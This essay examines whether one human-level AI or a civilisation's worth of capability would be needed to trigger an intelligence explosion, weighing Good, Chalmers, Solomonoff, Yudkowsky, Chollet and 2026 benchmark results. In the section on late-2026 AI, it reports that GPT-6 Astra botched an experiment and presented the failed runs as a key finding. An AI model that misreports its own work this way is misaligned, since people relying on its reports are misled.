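# Could a human-level AI trigger an intelligence explosion, or would it take the capability of a whole civilisation?

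## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) that keeps accelerating because each generation of AI helps to build the next. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965, when he argued that a machine cleverer than any person would also be better than any person at designing machines. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Ord (2026) notes that leading AI companies increasingly talk about having AI systems do more of the work of building their successors.

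The question is whether an AI as able as one person would start an intelligence explosion, or whether that would take something much larger. One person's ability may not be enough, because nobody has ever designed a mind alone. Today's AI is the work of many thousands of researchers and engineers, who rely on mathematics and software that others left them, on chips that only a few factories in the world can make, and on money and electricity from the rest of the economy. An AI that matches one of those people matches only a small part of what produced it. But an AI is a program, so a company that has one and enough computers can run a thousand copies.

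### Three thresholds

Writers on the subject often run together levels of capability that may lie far apart.

The lowest proposed trigger is a single human-level system, an AI that can do the intellectual work of one capable person at similar speed and cost. In the classic argument for an explosion, the trigger is at or a little above this level. The machine Good described was much more capable, since it far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity, so the claim that human level is enough is bolder than his.

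A much higher threshold is a population of human-level systems equal to the workforce of the whole field that builds AI. If ten thousand people work in that field, one such system adds a ten-thousandth to its workforce, and ten thousand double it. People who stress copying hold that the step from one system to ten thousand is short, because nobody has to raise or educate the copies. According to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, and over eight days more than 1,000 agents (AI programs that each carry out a task largely unsupervised) wrote, tested and reviewed the code until it worked. A thousand agents still don't amount to a whole research field, and their task was one that people have done many times, with a result that is easy to check because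 an operating system either starts up or doesn't.

At a still higher level, a system can also supply or replace the chips, power, data and money that the field depends on. Some of this can happen through ordinary commerce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI raises economic output, the output pays for more computing and data, and these make AI more capable again. The loop can run through a whole economy or through the revenue of one firm. Those who think that invention comes mostly from civilisations, and very little from individual minds, put the trigger at or near this level. In their view, AI is the product of a civilisation-scale capability, meaning the combined ability of a society's people, institutions, knowledge, machines and supply chains.

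An intermediate view is that a population of AI systems working as researchers could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone keep progress accelerating while the number of chips and human staff stays fixed. If that is right, the explosion would need the wider economy to keep running but not to grow.

Much of the dispute is about how long it would take to get from a human-level system to a civilisation's worth of ability. Two people can agree on what level of capability would trigger an intelligence explosion and still expect very different futures. Both may think that a human-level system is only a single extra researcher, but one may expect the gap to take decades to close while the other expects copying and trade to close it within months.

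### Three kinds of growth

"Runaway" can describe several kinds of growth. In steady exponential growth, a quantity rises by the same percentage every year, like money at a fixed rate of interest, so it always takes the same time to double. In accelerating growth, the percentage itself keeps rising, so the doublings come closer together. Some accelerating curves stay finite at every future date, while others reach infinity on a particular date.

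The table compares one curve of each kind. All three start at 1 and take two years to double for the first time.

| Years from the start | Steady exponential | Rising rate, always finite | Infinite at year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | no finite value |
| 6 | 8 | 128 | – |
| 8 | 16 | 32,768 | – |

The steady curve doubles every two years. The always-finite curve doubles once in its first two years, twice in the next two, then four times, then eight. Mathematicians call this second pattern doubly exponential growth.

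The curve that reaches infinity comes from a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells. Suppose AIs do the research that makes computers faster. Each time computer speed doubles, the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. After t years, computer speed is 4/(4 − t) times its starting level. This curve is a hyperbola, which is why economists call such growth hyperbolic.

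The curves lie close together for the first three years, at 2.8, 3.6 and 4. With noisy measurements, someone living through the early part of an explosion might not be able to tell which curve they were on.

Hardly anyone expects a literal infinity, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical study of how the date of such an event might be forecast, reports that proponents of the standard growth model take its infinity as the point where the model breaks down. The paper also gives a reason for caution, since an earlier hyperbolic model predicted that world population would become infinite in November 2026, and it is still finite. Exponential models eventually fail too, and most turn out to describe the early part of an S-shaped curve that levels off at some limit. The argument about AI depends on how far capability would climb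 before its growth slowed. A model that failed only after a millionfold rise would have been right about most of what people care about.

Ord also argues that infinity is harder to reach than Solomonoff's sum suggests, because each full cycle of AI improving AI takes some time, called the generation time. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, feedback grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound must cross the gap before it is amplified again. The steps in AI development may last months or years. If a cycle can never take less than some minimum, even an hour, then only a finite number of cycles fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite, however large the steps become. Growth can reach infinity in a limited time only if the cycles shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit. Growth with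 a fixed cycle can still be faster than any exponential, and Ord concludes that when AI improves AI in discrete steps, an explosion would normally be of this always-finite kind.

The numbers in such a table still need a unit, and intelligence has no agreed one. Recent models of an intelligence explosion mostly use computational efficiency instead, which is in effect how much AI labour a given amount of computing will yield. Ord remarks that these models really describe an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He treats this as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer as well as more efficient.

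### Elasticity, complements and substitutes

This debate takes much of its vocabulary from economics, including the term elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay the same. If a café opens for 10 per cent longer each day and sells 5 per cent more coffee, the elasticity of its sales to its opening hours is about 0.5. In the ten-thousand-person field above, one extra researcher increases staff by 0.01 per cent. If the elasticity of progress to staff is 0.5, progress speeds up by 0.005 per cent, which is too little to notice. Whether AI research can feed on itself depends on a chain of such elasticities, linking AI capability to the amount of research and research back to AI capability.

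Two inputs are complements when a shortage of one limits the value of adding more of the other. A bakery with one oven gains little from a tenth baker, who would have to wait to use it. Two inputs are substitutes when one can replace the other, as margarine can replace butter in most cakes. Both are usually matters of degree, and the degree depends on how much of each input there already is, so the same bakery may have gained a lot from its second baker.

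AI research combines thinking with experiments, and experiments use large amounts of computing power. If thinking and experiments are strong complements, a million AI researchers will wait for the same chips, and most of their ability will go to waste. If they are good substitutes, better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed, and nearly all of that ability will be useful. Cunningham and colleagues also list human labour and training data as possible bottlenecks. A feedback loop that is strong today could weaken if one of these inputs stays scarce as AI ability becomes plentiful.

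### Automation, acceleration and infinity

The process that might lead to an intelligence explosion is usually called recursive self-improvement, but writers use the term for very different things. Ord applies it to everything from people doing nearly all the work with some help from AI to AI doing all of it. Others use it only for the fully automated case. In the broad sense, recursive self-improvement is already under way, because AI is helping to make more capable AI. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, in a passage that the newsletter writer thezvi quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

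Because the term is so loose, Cunningham and colleagues define three events that people often confuse.

Full automation of AI research becomes possible when AI can, on its own, make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. This definition concerns ability, so a laboratory could reach this point and still employ people because of regulation or slow organisational change.

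Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems are enough to make AI progress accelerate, even if outside inputs such as human staff or computing don't grow.

Infinite growth means capability goes to infinity in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase "intelligence explosion" for this case. Common usage is looser and covers any self-feeding rise that keeps accelerating, so "infinite growth" is a safer name for the infinite case.

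Automating research does not necessarily accelerate it. Imagine a laboratory that replaces a thousand researchers with a thousand AI systems of the same ability and cost. At first, it progresses at the same rate as before. The systems will then improve, but if each improvement is much harder to find than the last, the gains in ability will not keep up with the difficulty and growth will slow. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection to Good, who claimed that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design machines. Progress can also accelerate without full automation. People can keep doing some of the work, as long as progress does not depend on hiring ever more of them.

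Acceleration can also stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model-building far more than with others, and they think the likely result is a series of growth spurts. Some of the easy parts have little room for improvement. If the code that runs a model's calculations already uses half of what a chip can do, better code can at most double its speed. An acceleration might also stay narrow. AI could become very good at tuning algorithms, where a computer can check each result, but much less good at work whose quality is hard to judge. The effect on the wider economy would then be smaller than the effect on the benchmarks.

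### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI has passed human level in some kinds of work and remains below it in others, so "human-level" does not mark a single threshold. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with one delivered by a paid professional, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did at least as well as the professional on 41.3 per cent of projects, up from 2.5 per cent for the best system thirteen months earlier, according to a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). The report adds that the projects took people 29 hours on average and that the test leaves out manual work, conversations with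 clients and jobs that last for months. AI's performance in research is also uneven. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, as thezvi reported in *AI #196*. Yet when the research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks done by its own staff, the best model met only 65 per cent of the standards it applies to employees, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*. One model, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment that allowed so little text that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. A later round included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which also fell short of the employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

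This unevenness complicates the lowest threshold. When one leading model helps to prove a famous conjecture and another, from a rival company, misreads its own botched experiment, it is hard to say how many people the AI of late 2026 is equivalent to. AI research needs both mathematical skill and judgement about experiments, and how much a weakness in one matters depends on whether they are complements. If they are, a model's judgement will limit how fast research goes, however good the model is at proofs. If a model can instead make up for poor judgement by trying a thousand ideas and checking them all, it may not need to be human-level in every respect before it speeds up research.

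## The case that one human-level system would be enough

The original argument for an intelligence explosion fills one paragraph of a paper that is mostly about how brains and machines might store meaning. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Written out step by step, his argument goes like this:

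1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same is true of each successor, so machine intelligence keeps rising and leaves human intelligence far behind.

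Good did not explain why the process would repeat. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied that step, number 4 in this list, in *The Singularity* (2010).

Good's machine is far more than human-level. If a machine only equals a capable engineer, it follows only that the world has one more capable engineer. Good had set a lower threshold six years earlier in an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), where he said that a machine need only be "good enough" to be put to work on a better one, and that an explosion would then clearly occur. The case for a human-level trigger depends on showing that one capable person's ability is good enough in this sense, or nearly so.

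Good also compared his machine with "any man", whereas the people who design advanced machines work in teams, companies and whole industries. A machine could be a better designer than each of the thousands of people who built it and still be worse than all of them together. It might then be unable to design anything better than itself, and there would be no explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an explosion as a process that leads from human-level AI to systems far surpassing "biological humanity as a whole". They compare AI with a collective only at the end of the process, but step 4 requires a machine that already outdoes its whole design team.

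One reply is that crowds think badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) mentions the chess match that Garry Kasparov won against "the World", a large crowd of players who voted on each move. But a chess position is small enough for one person to hold in mind, unlike everything that goes into building an AI.

### How a human-level system might climb higher

Later writers fill the gap between a human-level system and Good's machine with advantages that a computer has over a brain.

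The most obvious advantage is speed. Good expected computers to send signals perhaps a million times faster than the brain does. Yudkowsky puts more weight on the number of steps that can happen in sequence. A neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, so a one-second thought can contain only about a hundred sequential steps. An ordinary processor of 2013 could run about 100 trillion steps in a day. People talking without a break for 150,000 years, at one remark every five seconds, would make about a trillion remarks. Each processor step is tiny, though, and Yudkowsky concedes that the first advanced AI might think slowly if it already needed a large share of the world's computers.

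A machine can also work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as someone with a 40-hour job.

A human-level system can be given more memory and computing capacity. Good (1962) suggested that a machine might improve itself simply by becoming larger. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) thought that multiplying a machine's capacity several times would increase its scientific output by a much larger factor. Two scientists can share ideas only through the narrow channel of speech, while the parts of one large machine would have full access to each other's contents.

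A human-level AI could also improve itself by rewriting its own code. Writing, science and computers all made people more effective, but none of them let anyone enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. Yudkowsky thinks this is why human history is a poor guide to how fast an AI might grow. The advantage is more limited for today's systems, because a large language model's abilities are stored in billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can yet edit those numbers as a programmer edits a line of code. However, an AI can rewrite the program that trains its successor.

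Finally, human skill at designing minds may be a low standard to beat. Evolution shaped people to make bows and arrows and to outwit one another, and Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that such brains can write programs at all. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. A system might be far better than people at AI research while still ordinary, or worse, at other things.

A human-level system that worked four times the usual hours and thought ten times as fast as a person would do the work of forty people, adding 0.4 per cent to a field of ten thousand. To matter on its own, one system would have to think hundreds or thousands of times as fast as a person, or think better as well as faster.

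### Chalmers's version

Chalmers gave the argument a form in which each assumption is easier to see. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
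3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so the argument could succeed without anything that most people would call an explosion.

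The step from AI to AI+ bears most directly on whether a human-level system could trigger an explosion. Chalmers supports this step with the idea of an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron is not obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy would only match the original more closely. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

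Events since 2010 have supported this premise. The leading systems of 2026 all come from machine learning, and their makers have kept extending the method, with large gains on tests such as the Remote Labor Index. But those makers are large companies with many researchers and chips. Their success shows that the method is extendible, but not whether a single human-level system could extend it.

To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence reaches a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. Chalmers also considers shrinking gains, where a 10 per cent improvement leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. These gains compound to only about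 21 per cent, however many generations follow. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not necessarily better designers.

If the thesis is false, people could still build AI+ by extending their own methods, but it would not lead to an intelligence explosion. Each new system would improve on the last by less and less, and progress would again depend on human input.

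Chalmers thinks the thesis is plausible, though he calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle in the nature of intelligence itself. He points out that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, over enough generations to get well past human level. He also argues that small differences in ability can have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer where an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Turing's contemporaries had the same libraries and much the same education, so the example shows that individual talent can matter a great deal when other resources are available, though it is little evidence of what talent can do when they are scarce.

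The difficulty with "any man" also arises in Chalmers's argument. He defines AI+ by comparison with the most intelligent single human, but the formal version of his argument starts the series of designers with "us" and requires that we can create a system better than ourselves at creating systems. If "us" means humanity with all its laboratories, a machine cleverer than any one person may not yet be the next member of the series.

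### What speed alone could do

Speed is the easiest advantage to model, and Chalmers notes that even a limited gain in intelligence would have some of the effects of an explosion if it came with a large gain in speed. Ord describes a toy model from Solomonoff in which the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take four years.

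The later steps are very demanding. Designing, making and installing a new generation of computers can take only six and a half weeks for the fifth doubling, 34 hours for the tenth and two minutes for the twentieth. If the doublings stopped after the fifth, computers would still be 32 times as fast as at the start.

Ord lists several constraints that the model leaves out. Making chips faster has required increasing amounts of capital, and more and more researchers as the easy improvements ran out. Physics limits how far chips can improve. The model also treats research as if it consisted entirely of thinking, but factories take time to produce a new kind of chip, however quickly its designers think.

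Solomonoff is more careful in his own paper and doesn't put the trigger at one human-level machine. One of his milestones is a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science. The next is a machine, or set of machines, with the capacity of the whole computer science community. He allowed about ten years between them, enough to build ten thousand copies of the original machine while the cost of computing halved every four years. The halving time would fall to two years only when the artificial community had grown as large as the human one.

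His mathematics makes the reason plain. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on machines, and t is time in years. Then:

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c, where A = (ln 2)/4

The first equation says that money buys artificial researchers, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. According to the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. The value of A makes the cost halve every four years as long as c stays at 1. Together they give:

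dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Because of the squared term, the community grows faster the larger it is, and it reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive level of spending. If R = 1, spending is enough to buy a second computer science community in one year at the starting price, and the community reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Spending affects the timing surprisingly little because the price falls so fast towards the end.

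In the same model, one human-level machine has almost no effect. Adding it to a community of ten thousand raises c from 1 to 1.0001, which would bring forward the next halving of cost, otherwise four years away, by about three and a half hours. In an afterthought, Solomonoff suspected that matching the whole community might take much less computing than he had assumed, by a factor of at least 3 to 10, because one big machine shares ideas internally so much better than people do. The threshold would then be lower, but still hundreds or thousands of times one person's capacity.

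Like later modellers, he did not take the infinity literally. He thought the weak point in his equations was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past progress had depended on radically new technologies, such as vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he had only faith, based on that record, that more would be discovered.

A different objection is that speeding up minds need not make them more intelligent. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world. If its owners speed up the minds and their surroundings together, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. If the owners use the extra computing to add more inhabitants instead, no individual becomes more intelligent. Outside observers would see activity become too fast to follow, and eventually they could not tell whether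 it was intelligent. In the extreme case, speed would explode without either the inhabitants or the observers experiencing an intelligence explosion.

Hutter also asks whether intelligence has a ceiling. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy, so no player, however fast, can do better than follow it. Hutter helped to develop a formal measure of intelligence that averages an agent's success over all the environments it might face. Every agent scores between 0 and 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but better machines could come closer to it. Hutter doubts that people are already near that ceiling, though he can't rule it out.

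Hutter's objection is strong against anyone who infers superhuman insight from faster chips, but weaker against the claim that AI research would accelerate. If the minds speed up but their surroundings do not, Hutter himself expects better decisions in a given amount of outside time, until the minds run short of information. A thousand years of ordinary thinking packed into one year could produce many new algorithms even if none of the thinkers was a genius, though the number would depend on how often they had to stop and wait for an experiment. However, Hutter finds an intelligence explosion implausible if the supply of computing is fixed, even with better algorithms. That counts against a software intelligence explosion, but he does not estimate how much better algorithms could get.

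### What evolution suggests about the returns

Yudkowsky agrees that speeding people up would not make them superintelligent. He expects extra computing power to yield the least when it is used to run more minds, more when it is used for larger or faster minds, and the most when it is used for better-designed minds. He thinks no number of chimpanzees can match one human's intellectual work. He therefore expects the largest gains when an AI improves its own design and then uses the improved design to look for further improvements. He earlier called a program built to do this a "seed AI".

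He illustrates what such reinvestment could lead to with a number from nuclear physics, k. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom, which releases more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons each one leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. In the first working pile, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay. With the same k and no need for the delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the size of the return and how long it takes to arrive.

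If the returns on thinking are below 1 in this sense, an AI that works on itself soon runs out of improvements, as would happen if each step in ability took ten times the effort of the one before. If they are slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth as earlier inventions did, and no single system makes much difference to the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky himself expects returns well above 1, with short delays, since an AI could rewrite software or rent computers without waiting for anyone to build a factory.

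Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from human evolution. Getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and then to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long for the second step as for the first. Human brains are also about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, even though they use about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, any improvement in the brain's workings should have led to smaller brains that did the same job on less food, but brains grew. Yudkowsky infers that, on the way to human level, better design made additional brain tissue more valuable and the returns did not fall steeply.

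All of this came from natural selection, which works by blind trial and error and did not get better at it over time: *Homo erectus* did not help design *Homo sapiens*. An AI that could improve AI would be different, because each gain would make it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky argues that if constant outside pressure produced steady progress, pressure that grows with its own results should produce accelerating progress.

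The inference has several weak points, most of which Yudkowsky names himself. Selection for intelligence may have become stronger over time, in which case steady progress would hide falling returns. Intelligence had to evolve on our planet for us to be discussing it, so the evolutionary record may make it look easier to evolve than it is. Evolving a brain and programming an AI almost certainly differ in difficulty. Part of the gap between people and chimpanzees may also come from language and shared knowledge, a one-time gain that an AI could not repeat just by having a better brain. Yudkowsky replies that it would be odd if a species as young as ours had already passed every important threshold.

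He also concluded from the fossil record that intelligence had not needed exponentially more computing power. AI since 2013 has not fitted this conclusion well, because its large advances have come with enormous increases in the computing power used for training. He allowed that someone might set off an explosion by running a promising design on vastly more hardware, in which case the requirements for an explosion would include the cost of that hardware.

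### How little might be enough

Yudkowsky thinks that Good asked for much more than was necessary. An AI that is good at building AI could start the process while it was still poor at other things, such as persuading people. It might not even have to be as good a computer scientist as a human. Natural selection produced human intelligence without doing any computer science, though by one rough estimate it went through between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms. A program might be less intelligent than human researchers but try far more ideas, while searching much more efficiently than evolution did. Yudkowsky grants that this may not work. Mice would probably do no better than chance at redesigning mice, and an AI may similarly be unable to improve itself much until it can do real computer science.

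He expects an AI that works on itself without outside help to either get stuck or break through into rapid growth, with little in between. He thinks one that made slow, steady progress would already be moving towards the breakthrough. The AI systems of 2026 are not a proper test of this prediction, because people still work alongside them and supply what they lack.

Yudkowsky gives a range for the threshold. The bottom is something like an improved optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, and he thinks an explosion would take much more than that. The top is a machine equivalent of John von Neumann running fast and in parallel. Von Neumann, a mathematician, is his standard example of extreme human intelligence. Yudkowsky guesses that the threshold is between the two, significantly below the top.

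His reason for the upper limit is that such a machine would explore computer science more deeply and widely than all previous AI designers had, so if it could not build something better than itself, people could not either. The reasoning is persuasive, but a machine that outdoes every AI designer so far is more capable than a whole research field, and so far more capable than one person. Yudkowsky's guess that a less capable machine would be enough has much less support, and he says that it rests mostly on ignorance of where in the range the true threshold lies.

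## The case that civilisation, not the individual mind, does the inventing

Nobody has ever built an AI alone, so a machine that only matches one person may not be able to build its own successor. François Chollet, the Google engineer who created the popular neural-network toolkit Keras, developed this objection in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion".

Chollet thinks a brain can do very little by itself. People solve problems with the help of language, books, computers, mathematics and institutions, and in his view most human intelligence resides in these things. He argues that this is why an exceptional IQ does not bring exceptional power, and why no person has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own. If people do build a superhuman AI, Chollet argues, it will be the work of civilisation, with billions of brains adding to a common stock of knowledge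 over thousands of years. He expects the AI to be one contributor among many, as each of us is now, and no more able than we are to design something greater than itself. Civilisation has long been improving its own problem-solving by using its tools to make better tools. Chollet thinks this progress has been roughly linear, and he expects AI to join the process without changing its pace much.

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He was trying to show only that Chollet's arguments don't rule out an explosion, which is easier than proving that one will happen. His replies could therefore all be correct even if an explosion is unlikely.

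### How much a brain can do without its surroundings

Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. He argues that in practice every intelligence is specialised, an octopus's for being an octopus and a person's for being a person. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it is hard-wired for a body with hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head. He adds that children who grow up in the wild can no longer learn language when they return to human company. He compares the brain to a factory's conveyor belt, because speeding up the belt does not raise output if nothing else in the factory changes.

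Yudkowsky points out that "every possible problem" includes worlds without any patterns, where the past is no guide to the future. Our world has patterns, and some methods can exploit a wider range of them than others. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule, a simple way to predict the tosses of a coin that may not be fair. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at:

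(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of another head at 5/6. If a coin is bent so that it lands heads 73 per cent of the time, a rule with that figure built in does best, but Laplace's rule does almost as well within a couple of hundred tosses. If the coin lands heads only 7 per cent of the time, Laplace's rule still works, while the built-in rule predicts badly. This makes Laplace's rule more general in a way that matters in practice. A person is more general still. If heads and tails alternate, a person soon notices the pattern, while Laplace's rule only puts the chance of each at about half. People can even work on the Moon, though evolution never prepared them for it. A machine could be more general than a person in the same way.

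This answers the theorem, but minds may still depend heavily on their surroundings. Yudkowsky agrees that any general learner needs some experience before it becomes good at a particular task, but denies that this tells us how much it needs. He asks why it would matter if an AI needed three days to learn to control an octopus's body. He makes a similar point about children who grow up in the wild. The part of the brain that handles vision fails to develop properly without light in childhood, yet it contains a lot of inherited machinery. There was no selection pressure for brains that could manage without light or other people, because both were always there.

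In much of his essay, Chollet shows that intelligence depends on something and then treats that dependence as a tight limit, so it is reasonable to ask how tight the limit is. But Yudkowsky does not answer that question either. An AI that designs AI has to learn how trained models behave, and the coin example does not show whether that takes days or decades.

The AI systems of 2026 are also less like an isolated brain than those either writer had in mind in 2017. A large language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone uses it, and many models can search the internet and run programs. If most human intelligence is outside the brain, a good part of it is available to every new AI from the start. An AI is therefore much better placed than Chollet's "smart human raised in the jungle", who has no access to any of it. Chollet's claim that an AI would be only one contributor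 among many is harder to answer.

### Why the cleverest people don't run the world

Chollet argues that in practice people with extraordinary IQs don't take over the world or solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable, as they would if the quality of a brain decided what its owner could achieve. In *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, a clip from the AI Podcast, he says that many people alive today probably have minds as good as Einstein's but have never met the right problem at the right time, without which Einstein would have stayed a patent clerk.

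In a December 2017 response on his blog, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with this part of Chollet's essay. He writes that some individuals have changed history, but usually not through intelligence alone. He mentions William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who lived in obscurity as an adult.

Yudkowsky objects that people are all very much alike. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, and he could not have had much mental machinery that others lack. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten separate inherited parts, and half the population had each part. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts. Complex machinery must therefore be common to nearly everyone, and the differences between people are small adjustments to a shared design. On his view, inferring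 the limits of machines from the cleverest human is like inferring from the cleverest chimpanzee that no human could reach the Moon.

Yudkowsky is right that human variation does not limit what minds in general could do, but it is the most relevant evidence we have about a system at human level. Of the very capable people who join AI research every year, a few have made a great difference and most have made a small one, even though all of them can use everything civilisation has to offer. His reply works for a machine that thinks a million times as fast as a person. It is much weaker for a machine that thinks about as well and as fast as a good engineer, unless that machine can be improved or multiplied in ways the engineer cannot.

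### AlphaGo Zero and the human tradition of Go

Yudkowsky's favourite counter-example comes from the ancient Chinese board game Go, where one AI system took only days to overtake everything that generations of players had learned. Human players study old games and learn from stronger players, and not even the most talented person could reinvent the whole art alone and then beat a professional. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, also began with a large collection of human games, but its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with none. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts that AlphaGo Zero played itself millions of times and within days could beat the earlier versions that had defeated the world's best players. Yudkowsky puts the time at three days.

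Yudkowsky uses the case to challenge a premise he thinks Chollet needs, which is that once a civilisation has put great effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further alone. The premise was already false of chess in 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. Yudkowsky says that anyone who thinks it is true of building AI should explain what makes building AI special.

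The rules of Go are exact and short, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly with very little computation. Every game also has a clear winner, so AlphaGo Zero always had a reliable signal of whether its play was improving. An AI designer can easily check that a program runs faster, but has no final score to settle whether a new model is more intelligent in general. Trials are also expensive, because the only way to be certain that a training method works at full size is to train a full-size model, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Designers save money by testing ideas on small models, but what works on a small model may fail on a large one.

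Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* divides tasks by whether a computer can check the results, as it can in mathematics, programming and Go. An AI can generate many mathematical problems, keep the answers that are correct, and learn from those. In a simulated environment it can make billions of attempts, which is how AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo Zero, mastered chess in four hours of training. Most work in the outside world doesn't allow this kind of training. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research would therefore not be enough for superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. An AI that improved itself only against benchmarks might become excellent at benchmarks without getting much better at anything else.

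Designing AI is thus partly like Go, and the similar parts matter more than they did in 2017. Much of the work is writing and speeding up programs, and AI systems now succeed on problems with checkable answers in mathematics and programming as well as in games. But the models that succeed in mathematics and programming first learned from human work in those fields. AlphaGo Zero didn't need human games because its whole subject could be generated from a page of rules. Nobody has found a similar way to generate mathematics or AI research from scratch.

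A team at DeepMind devised AlphaGo Zero's method of learning and ran it on chips that other companies had made. Its skill at Go did not enable it to write a better Go program. A machine can evidently do without humanity's accumulated knowledge of a subject if someone gives it exact rules and enough computing power. Chollet's claim, however, is about where the method, rules and computers come from, and here they came from civilisation.

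### Whether human brains hold AI research back

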